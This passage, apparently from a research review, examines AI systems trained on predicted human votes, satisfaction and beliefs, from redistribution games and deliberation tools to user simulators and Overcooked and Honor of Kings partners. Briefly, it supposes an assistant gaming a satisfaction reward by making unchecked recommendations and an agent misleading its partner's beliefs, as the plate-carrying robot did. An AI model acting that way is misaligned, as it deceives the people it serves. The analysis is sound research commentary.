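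When endowments were unequal, the losing rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who together had three quarters of the votes. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned significantly less than under the other rule. Training with rational players had presumably made the predicted contributions too high. Even a perfect voting formula would not have prevented this failure, because it calculates votes from predicted payouts, and those were wrong.

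The votes only partly fit this explanation. The rule trained on imitated players won narrowly when the poorer players had 2 coins (55.4% of the votes) and 4 coins (51.4%), and more clearly when they had 6 (66.7%) and 8 (64.5%). With equal endowments, it received 47.9%, which was not a significant difference. Perhaps the poorer players in the most unequal groups cared less about the richest player's withdrawal because a rule that favoured them partly made up for it.

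To test the attitude model, the researchers would have to keep the imitation network and change only the voting formula. They could train one rule on the formula from the pilots and another on a simple guess, for example that people vote for whichever rule earns them more coins, and then have real players vote between the two. If the votes split equally, the human voting data would have added nothing to the plan. Koster and colleagues did not run this election. The formula uses only payouts that the computer already records, but the designers used the pilot votes to choose which function of those payouts to maximise.

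### When the majority outvotes someone

One obvious objection is that a rule can win under this objective by neglecting a minority. Suppose two rules are equally popular in a group whose players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins per round. One rule is then changed so that it moves 12 coins over the course of a game from the richest player to the other three. Each of the three gains 4 coins and now votes for that rule with probability 0.80, while the richest player votes for it with probability 0.16. The rule's expected share of the vote rises from 50% to 64%.

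The richest player has some protection, because the others depend on their contributions. A poor minority has less protection. If three players receive 10 coins per round and one receives 4, the poor player can contribute at most 4 of the group's 34 coins, so the others lose little if that player stops contributing.

Dividing payouts by endowments gives the poor player some protection. Taking 12 coins from them and giving 4 to each of the others would lower the expected vote to 48%, because losing 12 coins affects the poor player's vote more than gaining 4 affects a rich player's. But taking 30 coins and giving 10 to each of the others would raise it to 60%, because once a player is almost certain to vote against a rule, harming them further barely changes the objective.

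Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call the tyranny of the majority. They say it is less acute in their game because they chose endowments that match plausible income distributions, in which disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones. For other uses, they suggest adding terms to the objective to protect minorities, as laws often do. They present the method as a way to discover policies, and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them.

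The first reply covers only cases in which the minority is rich. The second would work in principle, but someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. The method was supposed to spare AI researchers from choosing the objective, and a protective term would bring back part of that choice.

### Learning the voting model from votes

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, uses the same investment game but replaces the handwritten formula with a model learned from people's votes. The voting model takes 120 numbers, which are every player's endowment, contribution and payout in all ten rounds, and multiplies each by a learned weight to score the game. It compares the scores of two games to predict which one a player will vote for. As before, a separate recurrent network predicts contributions.

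Balaguer and colleagues also trained their rule without a rival rule. People played two games under the current version and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers fitted both models to all the data so far, trained the rule to win simulated votes against copies of itself, and then had people play under the new version. After seven cycles involving 1,656 people in total, further training brought no useful improvement in simulation.

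With new players, the final rule received 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, close to the earlier rule's result. The difference from an even split just missed the usual significance threshold (p < 0.06). The researchers used about a quarter as many games as the earlier study and arrived at a similar rule, which treated low contributions even more harshly in later cycles. They did not have players vote between a rule trained with the learned voting model and one trained with the handwritten formula, so it is unclear whether learning from votes directly is better.

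*HCMD-zero* shows how quickly models of people go out of date. Models fitted in early cycles predicted contributions and votes less well in later cycles, which Balaguer and colleagues attribute to people behaving differently as the rule changed. Later models also had more data, which may explain part of the difference. Collecting data repeatedly deals with both problems, but it means letting people play under unfinished rules. The researchers point out that this is acceptable only where a bad rule can do no serious harm.

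### Statements chosen by predicted approval

Researchers have also used predicted approval to help groups find common ground. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements for each group. A second model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the statement with the highest predicted agreement overall.

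People significantly preferred these statements to those of a similarly trained language model without the final ranking step. This comes close to comparing the system with and without predicted approval, and predicting approval did improve the result. People also preferred the statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. But the system predicts whether people will agree with a statement, not what they think of the agent, and it makes a single choice without planning for how people will respond later.

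The system can give a minority more weight by how it combines the predictions. Suppose four people's predicted agreement with one statement is 6, 6, 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and with another it is 5, 5, 5 and 4. Choosing the highest average selects the first statement, at 5 compared with 4.75, while choosing the highest minimum selects the second, at 4 compared with 2. Bakker and colleagues tested both methods but found no reliable difference in people's average or lowest agreement. In another test, they left out some members' opinions without telling them, and those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

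*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, the Habermas Machine, which holds a simulated election. It predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements and combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice vote. Because it uses rankings, nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a statement. People then rank the leading statements themselves, which checks the predictions, before criticising the winner and receiving a revised version.

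In the 2024 experiments with this system, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at more than 56%. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. This supports Bakker and colleagues' finding that predictions of approval are useful for choosing between statements.

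Tessler and colleagues report that the system's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. However, a fair method of counting votes does not help people whose votes the model predicts badly. The predictions may be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English, and the group's statement would then reflect their views less well. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted votes and letting them correct mistakes.

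They also warn that maximising approval in a very large group could produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements, rather than a single one, that represents the group's opinions proportionally, so that a minority can have a statement of its own.

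## Simulated customers who act and score the service

The simulated voters in the redistribution game had one part that predicted their contributions and another that predicted their votes. Some researchers build similar simulated customers to test task-oriented dialogue systems, which help people do specific things through conversation, such as booking a hotel or returning a parcel. A user simulator plays the customer's side of the conversation, and the ones described here also predict how satisfied the customer is.

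### Why acting is not enough

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) compares the usual ways of evaluating such assistants. Recorded conversations are cheap to reuse, but the customer in a recording can't react when a new assistant gives a different answer. Recruited users can react, but they cost money and behave differently once they have learned the task. A company can try a new version on its live customers, but this may annoy them if it works badly. A simulator can have a new conversation with every version under the same conditions.

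Balog and Zhai define user simulation as choosing the user's next action based on the task, the system, information about the user and the interaction so far, which makes it an action model. One common kind keeps a stack of things the customer still has to do or say, and takes the top item at each turn.

A simulator of this kind is a weak test because it keeps cooperating almost regardless of how the assistant behaves. Suppose two assistants both book the right hotel, but one asks for the price range three times. The simulated customer answers each time and gets the hotel, so both assistants count as successful. Counting turns would not distinguish the repeated questions from useful extra ones, which also make a conversation longer.

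An invented example shows what satisfaction could add. A customer wants a cheap hotel with parking. The assistant asks for the price range, the customer gives it, and the assistant asks again. Suppose dissatisfied customers answer a repeated question with probability 0.5, ask for a human with probability 0.3 and quit with probability 0.2. For other customers, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03.

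| Assistant's latest move | Customer is dissatisfied | Answers | Asks for a human | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the price range | 5% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Asks for it again | 60% | 66% | 21% | 13% |

An action model could learn the last three columns from the history alone, but it would not show that about 45% of the customers who answer the second time are dissatisfied. A developer who looked only at their actions would count them as retained.

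Predicting satisfaction and action together might make the predictions more accurate, bring a simulator's rankings of assistants closer to people's, or produce better assistants when developers train them with the simulator. Each benefit needs its own evidence, since a model can predict labels well and still rank assistants badly.

### Scores from people who were not the customers

Sun and colleagues built a dataset called User Satisfaction Simulation (USS) for the joint task. It contains 6,800 conversations from five existing collections. Nearly half come from JDDC, a collection of real Chinese customer-service conversations. The rest are in English and come from MultiWOZ and SGD, which cover bookings and other services, and ReDial and CCPE, which cover films. They kept only conversations in which a classifier detected a negative emotion, so USS should contain more dissatisfaction than ordinary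 service conversations do.

Forty hired annotators read the conversations and scored the customer's satisfaction before each customer message, using only the conversation up to that point. The table gives the scale in shortened form. The shares come from adding up the counts for the five collections.

| Score | What the assistant has done | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed to understand or fulfil the request | 0.2% |
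| 2 | Understood the request but did nothing to satisfy it | 8.5% |
| 3 | Partly satisfied the request or explained how to fulfil it | 82.9% |
| 4 | Satisfied the request, but with extra turns or unneeded information | 7.9% |
| 5 | Satisfied the request completely and efficiently | 0.5% |

At least three annotators scored each conversation, and a fourth checked the cases where all three disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.574, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because most scores are 3, two annotators who picked scores at random, with the same frequencies as in the data, would agree about 70% of the time. A kappa of 0.574 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 87% of turns. The researchers also removed work by annotators who were inconsistent with the others, which tends to raise kappa.

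Annotators gave these scores, whereas participants in the Hanabi study gave their own ratings. The scale describes how well the assistant handled the request, and the annotators knew only what was in the conversation. If two customers had written the same messages and received the same replies, the annotators would have had no basis for scoring them differently, even if one was furious, whereas the customers' own ratings could have differed. A model can still learn from the annotators' scores which parts of a conversation matter.

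Sun and colleagues also argue that different levels of satisfaction lead to different actions. Their evidence includes the percentages given earlier for what customers did after a misunderstanding. But they did not report these percentages separately for each level of satisfaction, so the figures do not show that satisfaction affected what customers did.

### Predicting the score and then the action

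Sun and colleagues trained one model for each of the two factors in the joint prediction. The first predicted satisfaction, and the second used that prediction to help predict the action. During training, the second model received the annotators' satisfaction score instead of the first model's prediction.

They tried recurrent networks, BERT (a language model trained on large amounts of text), and simple classifiers based on word counts. The table shows the best result from any model on each collection. Average recall is the share of turns with a given score that the model identifies correctly, averaged over the five scores. A model that always predicts 3 gets 0.20.

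| Collection | Average recall for satisfaction | F1 for dissatisfaction | Accuracy for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDDC | 0.339 | 0.185 | 62.3% |
| SGD | 0.293 | 0.086 | 66.1% |
| MultiWOZ | 0.256 | 0.238 | 51.9% |
| ReDial | 0.261 | 0.125 | 62.2% |
| CCPE | 0.237 | 0.274 | 67.4% |

The models were therefore poor at finding the dissatisfied customers a developer would most want to know about. Average recall is also unstable when some scores are rare. MultiWOZ has only 12 turns with a score of 1 and six with a score of 5, but these 18 turns determine two fifths of the average.

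The reported rank correlations between predicted and actual satisfaction are not good evidence of accurate prediction, even though some reach 0.89. One classifier has a rank correlation of 0.71 on CCPE, yet its average recall is exactly what it would get by always answering 3. A formula that doesn't correct for ties could produce this result when nearly all the scores are the same.

The researchers did not train an action model without the satisfaction input, so their results show how accurate the two models were when used in sequence, but not whether predicting satisfaction improved action prediction.

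### One model for satisfaction, action and words

*A Multi-Task Based Neural Model to Simulate Users in Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Kim and Lipani, 2022) replaced the two models with one. The model was T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. A short label at the start of the input determined whether it produced a satisfaction score, an action or the customer's next message. All the tasks shared the same parameters, so training on one could improve performance on another.

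They trained one version on satisfaction and action, and another on satisfaction, action and the message. The table compares both with Sun and colleagues' best results on the same collections.

| | MultiWOZ | SGD | CCPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average recall for satisfaction** | | | |
| Best separate models | 0.256 | 0.293 | 0.237 |
| T5: satisfaction and action | 0.535 | 0.449 | 0.222 |
| T5: satisfaction, action and message | 0.572 | 0.608 | 0.437 |
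| **Accuracy for action** | | | |
| Best separate models | 51.9% | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| T5: satisfaction and action | 61.6% | 63.0% | 54.4% |
| T5: satisfaction, action and message | 62.1% | 67.8% | 62.3% |

Learning to write the message improved both average recall and action accuracy in all three collections. The full version's messages were only slightly closer in meaning to the real ones than those of a T5 trained only to write messages. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the score rose from 0.318 to 0.327 for MultiWOZ, from 0.394 to 0.403 for SGD and from 0.394 to 0.410 for CCPE.

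Kim and Lipani did not train a T5 on satisfaction alone or on action alone, so these results don't show whether learning to predict one helps to predict the other. They attribute the first T5's advantage over the earlier models to learning both tasks together, but it could also come from T5 being a different and larger model.

The satisfaction results may also be inflated. Few turns had scores other than 3, so Kim and Lipani added copies of those turns with slightly altered wording. They describe this step before the split into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, the model could have been tested on near-copies of turns it was trained on.

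Their F1 figures give another reason for doubt. Kim and Lipani count any score above 2 as positive. A model that always predicted positive would have an F1 of 0.97 on the original MultiWOZ labels, but their two models have 0.90 and 0.84. Either the test set had many more low scores than the original data, or they calculated F1 differently from how they describe it.

Testing on a different collection avoids the problem of copied turns. In that test, the full T5 did only a little better than BERT, with an average recall of 0.23 to 0.28 compared with 0.21 to 0.25. So T5 may have learned much about each collection without learning to recognise dissatisfied customers in general.

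### Satisfaction from one turn to the next

A customer whom an assistant has already let down twice may be less forgiving the third time. Ye, Hu and Yilmaz (2023), in *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process*, built this idea into a satisfaction model. A Hawkes process describes events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In its standard form, the rate of events at time t is

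λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ ψ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate and each past event, at time tᵢ, adds an amount ψ that usually fades with time.

In a conversation, the timing is already known, because there is one satisfaction score per turn. Ye and colleagues therefore make the rates for the possible scores add up to 1 at every turn, so that each rate is a probability. In a slightly simplified form, the probability of score k is

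P(k) = (1 + e^(cₖ + xₖ)) ÷ Σ (1 + e^(cⱼ + xⱼ)),

where c depends on the conversation, x depends on the satisfaction predicted at each turn so far, and the sum runs over all the scores.

For example, suppose that c is 0 for "dissatisfied", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "satisfied". If the satisfaction history adds nothing, the probability of dissatisfaction is 26%. If earlier disappointments add 1.5 to the value for "dissatisfied", the probability rises to 49%, although the conversation's contribution is unchanged.

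Ye and colleagues compared their model with and without the satisfaction history on two collections, SGD and ReDial, and it did better with the history on both. They also trained the model with and without the task of recognising the customer's action, which directly tests whether learning about actions improves satisfaction predictions. The table shows F1 averaged over three levels of satisfaction, along with the published results for USDA, an earlier model by Deng and colleagues.

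| | MultiWOZ | SGD | JDDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkes model, satisfaction only | 55.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| Hawkes model, satisfaction and action | 55.6 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| USDA, satisfaction only | 48.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 |
| USDA, satisfaction and action | 50.6 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

Training the Hawkes model to predict actions as well as satisfaction made little difference in two collections and reduced F1 in the third, JDDC. Ye and colleagues attribute the reduction to JDDC's 236 action types. USDA gained more, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, but when Ye and colleagues ran it themselves, the changes were +2.5, +0.6 and −0.3 points. Action labels can help, but the benefit depends on the model and the data. These results do not show whether satisfaction labels improve action predictions.

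The F1 values are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues. Ye and colleagues' three levels must be more evenly distributed than the original five scores. Otherwise, always answering "neutral" would be right for 89% of MultiWOZ turns, far above the model's 58%.

The Hawkes model also has an easier task, because it reads the customer's reply before it estimates satisfaction. A reply such as "I already told you that" shows that the customer is dissatisfied. This is fine for grading finished conversations, but a simulated customer has to estimate its satisfaction before it writes the reply.

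### Ranking assistants as people do

The next claim is that a simulator that predicts satisfaction judges assistants better. The closest test is *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2022), whose team includes several of the researchers behind USS. Their simulator, MetaSim, starts with a goal, such as finding a cheap hotel with parking. At each turn, it looks up similar moments in recorded conversations, predicts the customer's satisfaction and action together, and writes a message.

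After the conversation, MetaSim scores the assistant by averaging two numbers. The first is 1 if the assistant solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. The second is the average predicted satisfaction, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An assistant that solves the problem with an average satisfaction of 0.5 scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

To test how well the simulator scores an assistant, the researchers deliberately weakened one by limiting how much of the conversation it could remember, removing keywords from its searches, or training it on less data. Each method gave three versions, including the original, and a good simulator should rank them in the intended order. Random guessing would get this order right one time in six, or about 17%. Forty people also talked to the MultiWOZ versions and rated them.

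| How often the judge gave the intended order | Memory | Search | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based simulator | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| Simulator that only learned to write messages | 31% | 37% | 33% |
| MetaSim | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| People | 44% | 41% | 43% |

MetaSim came closer than the other simulators to the human figures, and nearly matched the human figure for search. But for film recommendations and Chinese customer service, it gave the intended order only 17% to 21% of the time, which is close to guessing. The researchers scored each judge against the order they expected, so MetaSim and people could get similar scores while making different mistakes.

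MetaSim also differs from the message-writing simulator in several other ways, including the recorded conversations it looks up, so the lead of 2 to 3 percentage points might have nothing to do with satisfaction. Sun, Guo and colleagues did not test MetaSim with only the satisfaction score removed. They could do this without collecting new conversations by ranking the same simulated ones by success alone, then by success and satisfaction together.

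MetaSim and people both scored their satisfaction with three assistants from other researchers. MetaSim's average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 3, was 2.15 for DAMD, 2.74 for SOLOIST and 2.78 for GALAXY. People's averages were 1.79, 2.40 and 2.66, which put the assistants in the same order. The simulated success rates of 21%, 71% and 75% also give this order, so the satisfaction score added nothing to the ranking.

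### When success and satisfaction disagree

The damaged assistants are stronger evidence that success alone is not enough. The table shows how often each version succeeded with MetaSim as the customer, how often people said it had solved their problem, and how satisfied they were.

| Version of the assistant | Success with MetaSim | Success reported by people | People's satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
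| Undamaged | 80% | 40% | 3.54 |
| Remembers three sentences | 40% | 29% | 3.07 |
| Remembers one sentence | 27% | 12% | 2.32 |
| Searches with 40% of the keywords | 29% | 25% | 3.26 |
| Searches with 10% of the keywords | 7% | 13% | 3.24 |
| Trained on 10% of the data | 32% | 16% | 3.10 |
| Trained on 1% of the data | 25% | 2% | 2.55 |

MetaSim succeeded with the undamaged assistant twice as often as people did, although part of this gap may come from the different ways of measuring success. The ranking of assistants matters more than the success rate when choosing between them. Across the seven versions, the ranking by simulated success correlates at 0.86 with the ranking by people's reported success, but at only 0.39 with the ranking by their satisfaction. People had only about 500 conversations, so the order of the closely rated versions is uncertain.

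The largest disagreement concerns the assistant that searched with 10% of the keywords, which had the lowest success rate with MetaSim but the third-highest satisfaction among people. Sun, Guo and colleagues suggest that its recommendations looked plausible and were hard to judge. But people reported success only 13% of the time, so many apparently knew it had not solved their problem. Perhaps they gave it credit for fluent and polite replies.

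In a case like this, predicted satisfaction could make a simulator's ranking more like people's. But the researchers did not publish MetaSim's satisfaction predictions for the seven versions, so it is unclear whether MetaSim would have ranked this assistant higher.

The same case shows why satisfaction should not replace success. The assistant with 10% of the keywords had higher satisfaction than the one that remembered three sentences (3.24 compared with 3.07) but solved less than half as many problems. Averaging success and satisfaction as MetaSim does, with people's satisfaction rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives the assistant that solved more problems the higher score (0.40 compared with 0.35).

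### Training an assistant on simulated customers

The remaining claim is that an assistant serves people better if it has practised on simulated customers who can become dissatisfied. None of these four studies trained an assistant this way and tested it with real users. Sun, Guo and colleagues tested how good the simulator's judgements were, and Kim and Lipani left it to future work to design assistants that use predicted satisfaction to avoid disappointing people.

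Two assistants could train on simulators that differ only in whether satisfaction affects the customer's next action. Both would receive the same reward, for example one point for each completed booking. New customers would then use one assistant or the other and rate it. If the assistant trained with the satisfaction effect completed more bookings or got better ratings, the satisfaction model would have improved the simulation.

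The simulator's accuracy matters more when training an assistant than in a single comparison between assistants. A model trained on USS may rate nearly every conversation a 3, which would give the assistant little reason to avoid annoying people. If the model instead gives high scores to any fluent recommendation, an assistant rewarded for those scores could learn to recommend hotels without checking that they have parking. Maximising the feedback of real users can cause similar harm.

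Larger language models can simulate a customer from written instructions, without thousands of labelled conversations. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* does this with a prompt that estimates trust. This avoids the shortage of low scores in USS, but the estimates still need checking against ratings from people who used the same assistant. A useful check would include assistants that are pleasant but unhelpful, like the one with few keywords, because a simulator that can only recognise good service would still do well on the easier cases.

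## Game partners trained for the person's goals and beliefs

Researchers who build video game partners often train an agent with simulated people and then test it with real people. The studies of simulated customers lack that test. These game agents do not predict ratings, but two of them model something close to an attitude. One learned to help players achieve their personal goals in a battle game, and the other learned to take into account what its partner believes the agent is trying to do when it plans.

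### Imitated partners in Overcooked

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. They share a small kitchen and a score, so they lose time when they block each other or do the same job twice.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways to train a partner for this game. In the first, an agent practised with copies of itself, and in the second, with a population of other agents. For the third, the researchers built an action model by training a network to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games between humans in each of five kitchens. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well with this model.

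Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams whose agent had practised with a model that imitates people scored significantly higher than the other teams. The advantage was clear in three kitchens, and in the other two they did about as well as the better alternative. Carroll and colleagues suggest that errors in the action model limited the gain, since it predicted people very poorly in two of the kitchens. In simulation, a planner given an exact model of its partner's behaviour did well, but one that relied on the learned model got stuck in loops.

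Real people also adapted to their partners. Some agents stuck to one route through the kitchen, and people learned to keep out of the way. The imitation network could not adapt like this, so an agent that practised with it could not learn that people would.

### Asking players what they want

In Honor of Kings, two teams of five players, each controlling a hero, try to destroy the crystal in the other team's base. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from Wukong, an existing agent trained to win. Wukong sometimes ignores a human teammate who needs support or competes with them for a valuable monster.

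The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they try to achieve in a match. Players could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add their own. Besides winning, the most popular goals were getting a high MVP score (the game's measure of a player's performance), taking part in team fights, achieving highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources. The MVP score received more votes than winning.

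Gao and colleagues then wrote a "human reward" that adds up a player's progress towards the four personal goals. For example, a kill adds 1 point, a death subtracts 1, and a highlight adds 2. The votes therefore influenced the objective, but they were about the game, not the agent. The formula also gives every player the same goals with the same weights, although players voted for different goals.

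### Rewarding the agent for its help

Gao and colleagues measured how much better the player does with the agent than with an ordinary teammate. The simplest approach, adding the human reward to the agent's original reward, would also reward the agent for the many kills a good player gets without help.

They first paired the unmodified Wukong with a simulated player, a network trained to imitate human play. A value network learned to predict V(s), the human reward that this player would go on to earn from situation s. The researchers then stopped updating the value network and used it as a baseline for the new agent. If the player earns G after the agent takes action u, the gain is G − V(s). A second network, the gain network, learned M(s), the average gain among actions that help. The combined training signal is

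A(s, u) + α × [G − V(s) − M(s)],

where A(s, u) is how much better the action is than expected for the agent's original objective. The researchers set α, the weight on the player's goals, to 2. They also kept half of the training games free of simulated players, to preserve the agent's ability to win.

Suppose a player would earn 3 points with an ordinary teammate, and the agent has three options. Only the first has a positive gain, so M is 2.

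| Agent's action | Player earns | Gain | Gain minus M | A | Combined signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the player attack | 5 | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Continues with its own plan | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Takes the player's monster | 1 | −2 | −4 | +1 | −7 |

Training makes actions with a higher signal more likely, so the agent learns to help, although helping is the worst option for its original objective.

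However, V and M are the same for every action in a given situation. Without them, the three signals would be 9, 6 and 3, with the same gaps between them. In the standard theory of this kind of training, subtracting such a baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. In theory, then, the gain-based agent has the same goal as an agent that simply adds the human reward.

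In simulation, the agent with the simple sum followed the player for the whole match and won far less often than Wukong. The gain-based agent won only slightly less often than Wukong and improved most of the player's results more than the other agent did. The gain calculation probably made training more stable. The weight α may also have mattered, because the researchers chose it by testing the gain-based agent and used the same value for the other one. A lower weight might have kept the simple-sum agent from following the player so much.

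### What players achieved and what they thought

The tests with people had 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing whether these were Wukong or the gain-based version. Gao and colleagues left out the agent with the simple sum because it rarely won. After every match, players rated their teammates and their experience from 1 to 5.

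| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain-based agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
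| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With the gain-based agent, the weaker players did better on all four personal goals than the top players did with Wukong. They also won slightly less often. If each percentage comes from 150 matches, which fits all four win rates, the overall drop from 43% to 38% could easily be due to chance. Players clearly preferred the gain-based agent, even though it did not help them win more and they received an extra $2 for each win. In Hanabi, too, the team's score only weakly predicted people's ratings.

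The instructions may have widened the gap in ratings. They told players that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which was untrue of Wukong. Players who felt ignored by Wukong may have rated it lower partly because they had been promised help.

The comparison also changed three things at once, because the gain-based agent had a different objective, extra training and an additional input summarising the player's recent behaviour. The results show that players liked the resulting agent, but not whether it needed to predict what they would achieve with an ordinary teammate. Finding out would require a test with people that includes an agent using the simple sum with a better-chosen weight. The players' ratings were not used in training, and the value network predicts what players will achieve, not what they will think of the agent.

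### Planning for what the partner believes

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) deals with how people adapt to a partner. They watch what their partner does, guess its goal, and change their own plans to fit. The imitated Overcooked players did not adapt in this way.

In the main experiment, a person and an agent moved around an 8-by-8 grid. Each could reach a star or a triangle, and they earned points only if both reached the same shape without colliding. They could see each other but not communicate. In this study, the agent's intention is the shape it is heading for.

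The model of the person starts with an initial probability λ(g) for each of the agent's possible goals g. After watching the agent take actions a₁ to aₜ in situations s₁ to sₜ, the person's belief in goal g is

B(g) ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ, g),

where π is the probability that somebody heading for g would take that action. The published formula also includes the probability of each new situation, but this is the same for every goal and cancels out.

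The person updates their belief about the agent in the same way that a planner updates its belief about a hidden state. Suppose somebody heading for the star would move up with probability 0.6, and somebody heading for the triangle with probability 0.2. One upward move then raises the person's belief that the agent wants the star from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9.

To estimate π, the researchers trained a network to imitate 190 people who had played with an agent after being told which shape to reach. The network predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not been trained on, compared with 45% for a model that assumed they took the shortest path. Because π is estimated from human play, the belief model assumes that people interpret an agent's moves as if another person had made them.

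### Agents with and without the belief model

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two agents, each with a different simulated partner. Behavior-AI's partner imitated human movement but ignored what the agent did. Belief-AI's partner also imitated human movement, but it guessed the agent's goal and acted on the guess. Both agents tried to maximise the team's reward.

In simulation, each kind of partner did best with the agent that had trained with it. When the partner guessed the agent's goal, Belief-AI earned an average of 0.77 and Behavior-AI 0.66. Behavior-AI did better when the partner ignored the agent, earning 0.63 to Belief-AI's 0.58. The belief model would therefore help only if real people paid attention to the agent's moves.

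The researchers then randomly assigned 400 people to one of five agents, and each person played 30 games with their agent. Teams with Belief-AI did significantly better than all the others, including those with Behavior-AI (p < 0.0001). In a second experiment, with 300 people and smaller grids, Belief-AI again ranked above Behavior-AI.

In one layout, Belief-AI helped by moving up at the start, which suggested that it wanted the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. An agent that had practised with copies of itself moved down, which did not reveal its goal, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same shape as the agent. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to choose first, and Belief-AI had no clear advantage.

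The experiment also raises a doubt about the earlier Overcooked result. An agent that had practised with a varied population of artificial partners, without any human data, did not differ significantly from Behavior-AI. So some of the benefit of practising with imitations of people may come from their varied behaviour, which a good enough artificial population can also provide. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely, partly because their own population-trained agents did poorly.

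### How close this comes to a with-and-without test

This comparison meets most of the conditions for a with-and-without test. Both agents had the same objective and learned by the same method, and new people were randomly assigned to play with them. The difference between the agents was their model of the person, although it contained a belief and not an attitude.

But Behavior-AI's simulated partner could not respond to the agent's intentions. An action model that took the agent's past moves as input could in principle predict the same responses, as with the table-clearing robot's estimate of trust.

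The belief model did have a practical advantage. The people in the training data had been told which shape to reach, so the data contained no examples of anyone choosing a shape by watching the agent. A network that only imitated these people could not have learned to do this, however much of the history it received. The researchers used a theory of how people infer goals to supply this behaviour.

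That theory did not predict individual beliefs very well. In a separate test with two possible goals, 200 people watched an agent's moves and guessed where it was going. The belief model matched 58% of their guesses, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The people themselves identified the true goal only 59% of the time.

Belief-AI may have succeeded because practising with an observant partner taught it to make moves that were easy to interpret. Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave an agent extra reward when its moves revealed its goal according to the belief model, and people then guessed the goal much more accurately. It would be useful to compare Belief-AI with an agent that follows a fixed signalling rule, such as starting with a move away from the shape it does not want. If teams did equally well with both, the agent would not need to model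 beliefs during training.

### Why a belief is different from an evaluation

An agent can use its own goal to check whether a person is right about where it is going, but this doesn't show whether the person likes or trusts it. Someone might correctly see that the agent is going for the star and be annoyed that it always chooses first. Yu and colleagues report the teams' performance but no ratings of the agents, so it is unclear how people felt about following Belief-AI's lead.

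Belief and trust are more closely related when the two sides have different interests. A person may then have to work out whether the agent intends to help or take advantage of them, and believing that it intends to help is a large part of trusting it. This question hardly arises in the grid game because both players gain from the same outcome.

Shared rewards also gave Belief-AI an incentive to make its goal clear. With a selfish objective, an agent that plans for people's beliefs could benefit from misleading them, like the table-setting robot that carried one plate so that its partner would think carrying was hard.

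### Letting people choose the agent's behaviour

An agent could also learn what its partner wants by letting them say so. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained Overcooked agents whose behaviour people can adjust. During training, an agent receives the team's reward R plus extra rewards for its own actions:

R + w₁ × (dishes delivered) + w₂ × (onions put in a pot) + w₃ × (soups put in a dish).

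During training, the weight on each behaviour changes at random from game to game. The agent receives the weights as input, so it learns a different style of play for each combination. After training, a person can set a behaviour's weight to 1 to encourage it, −1 to discourage it, or 0 to leave it neutral.

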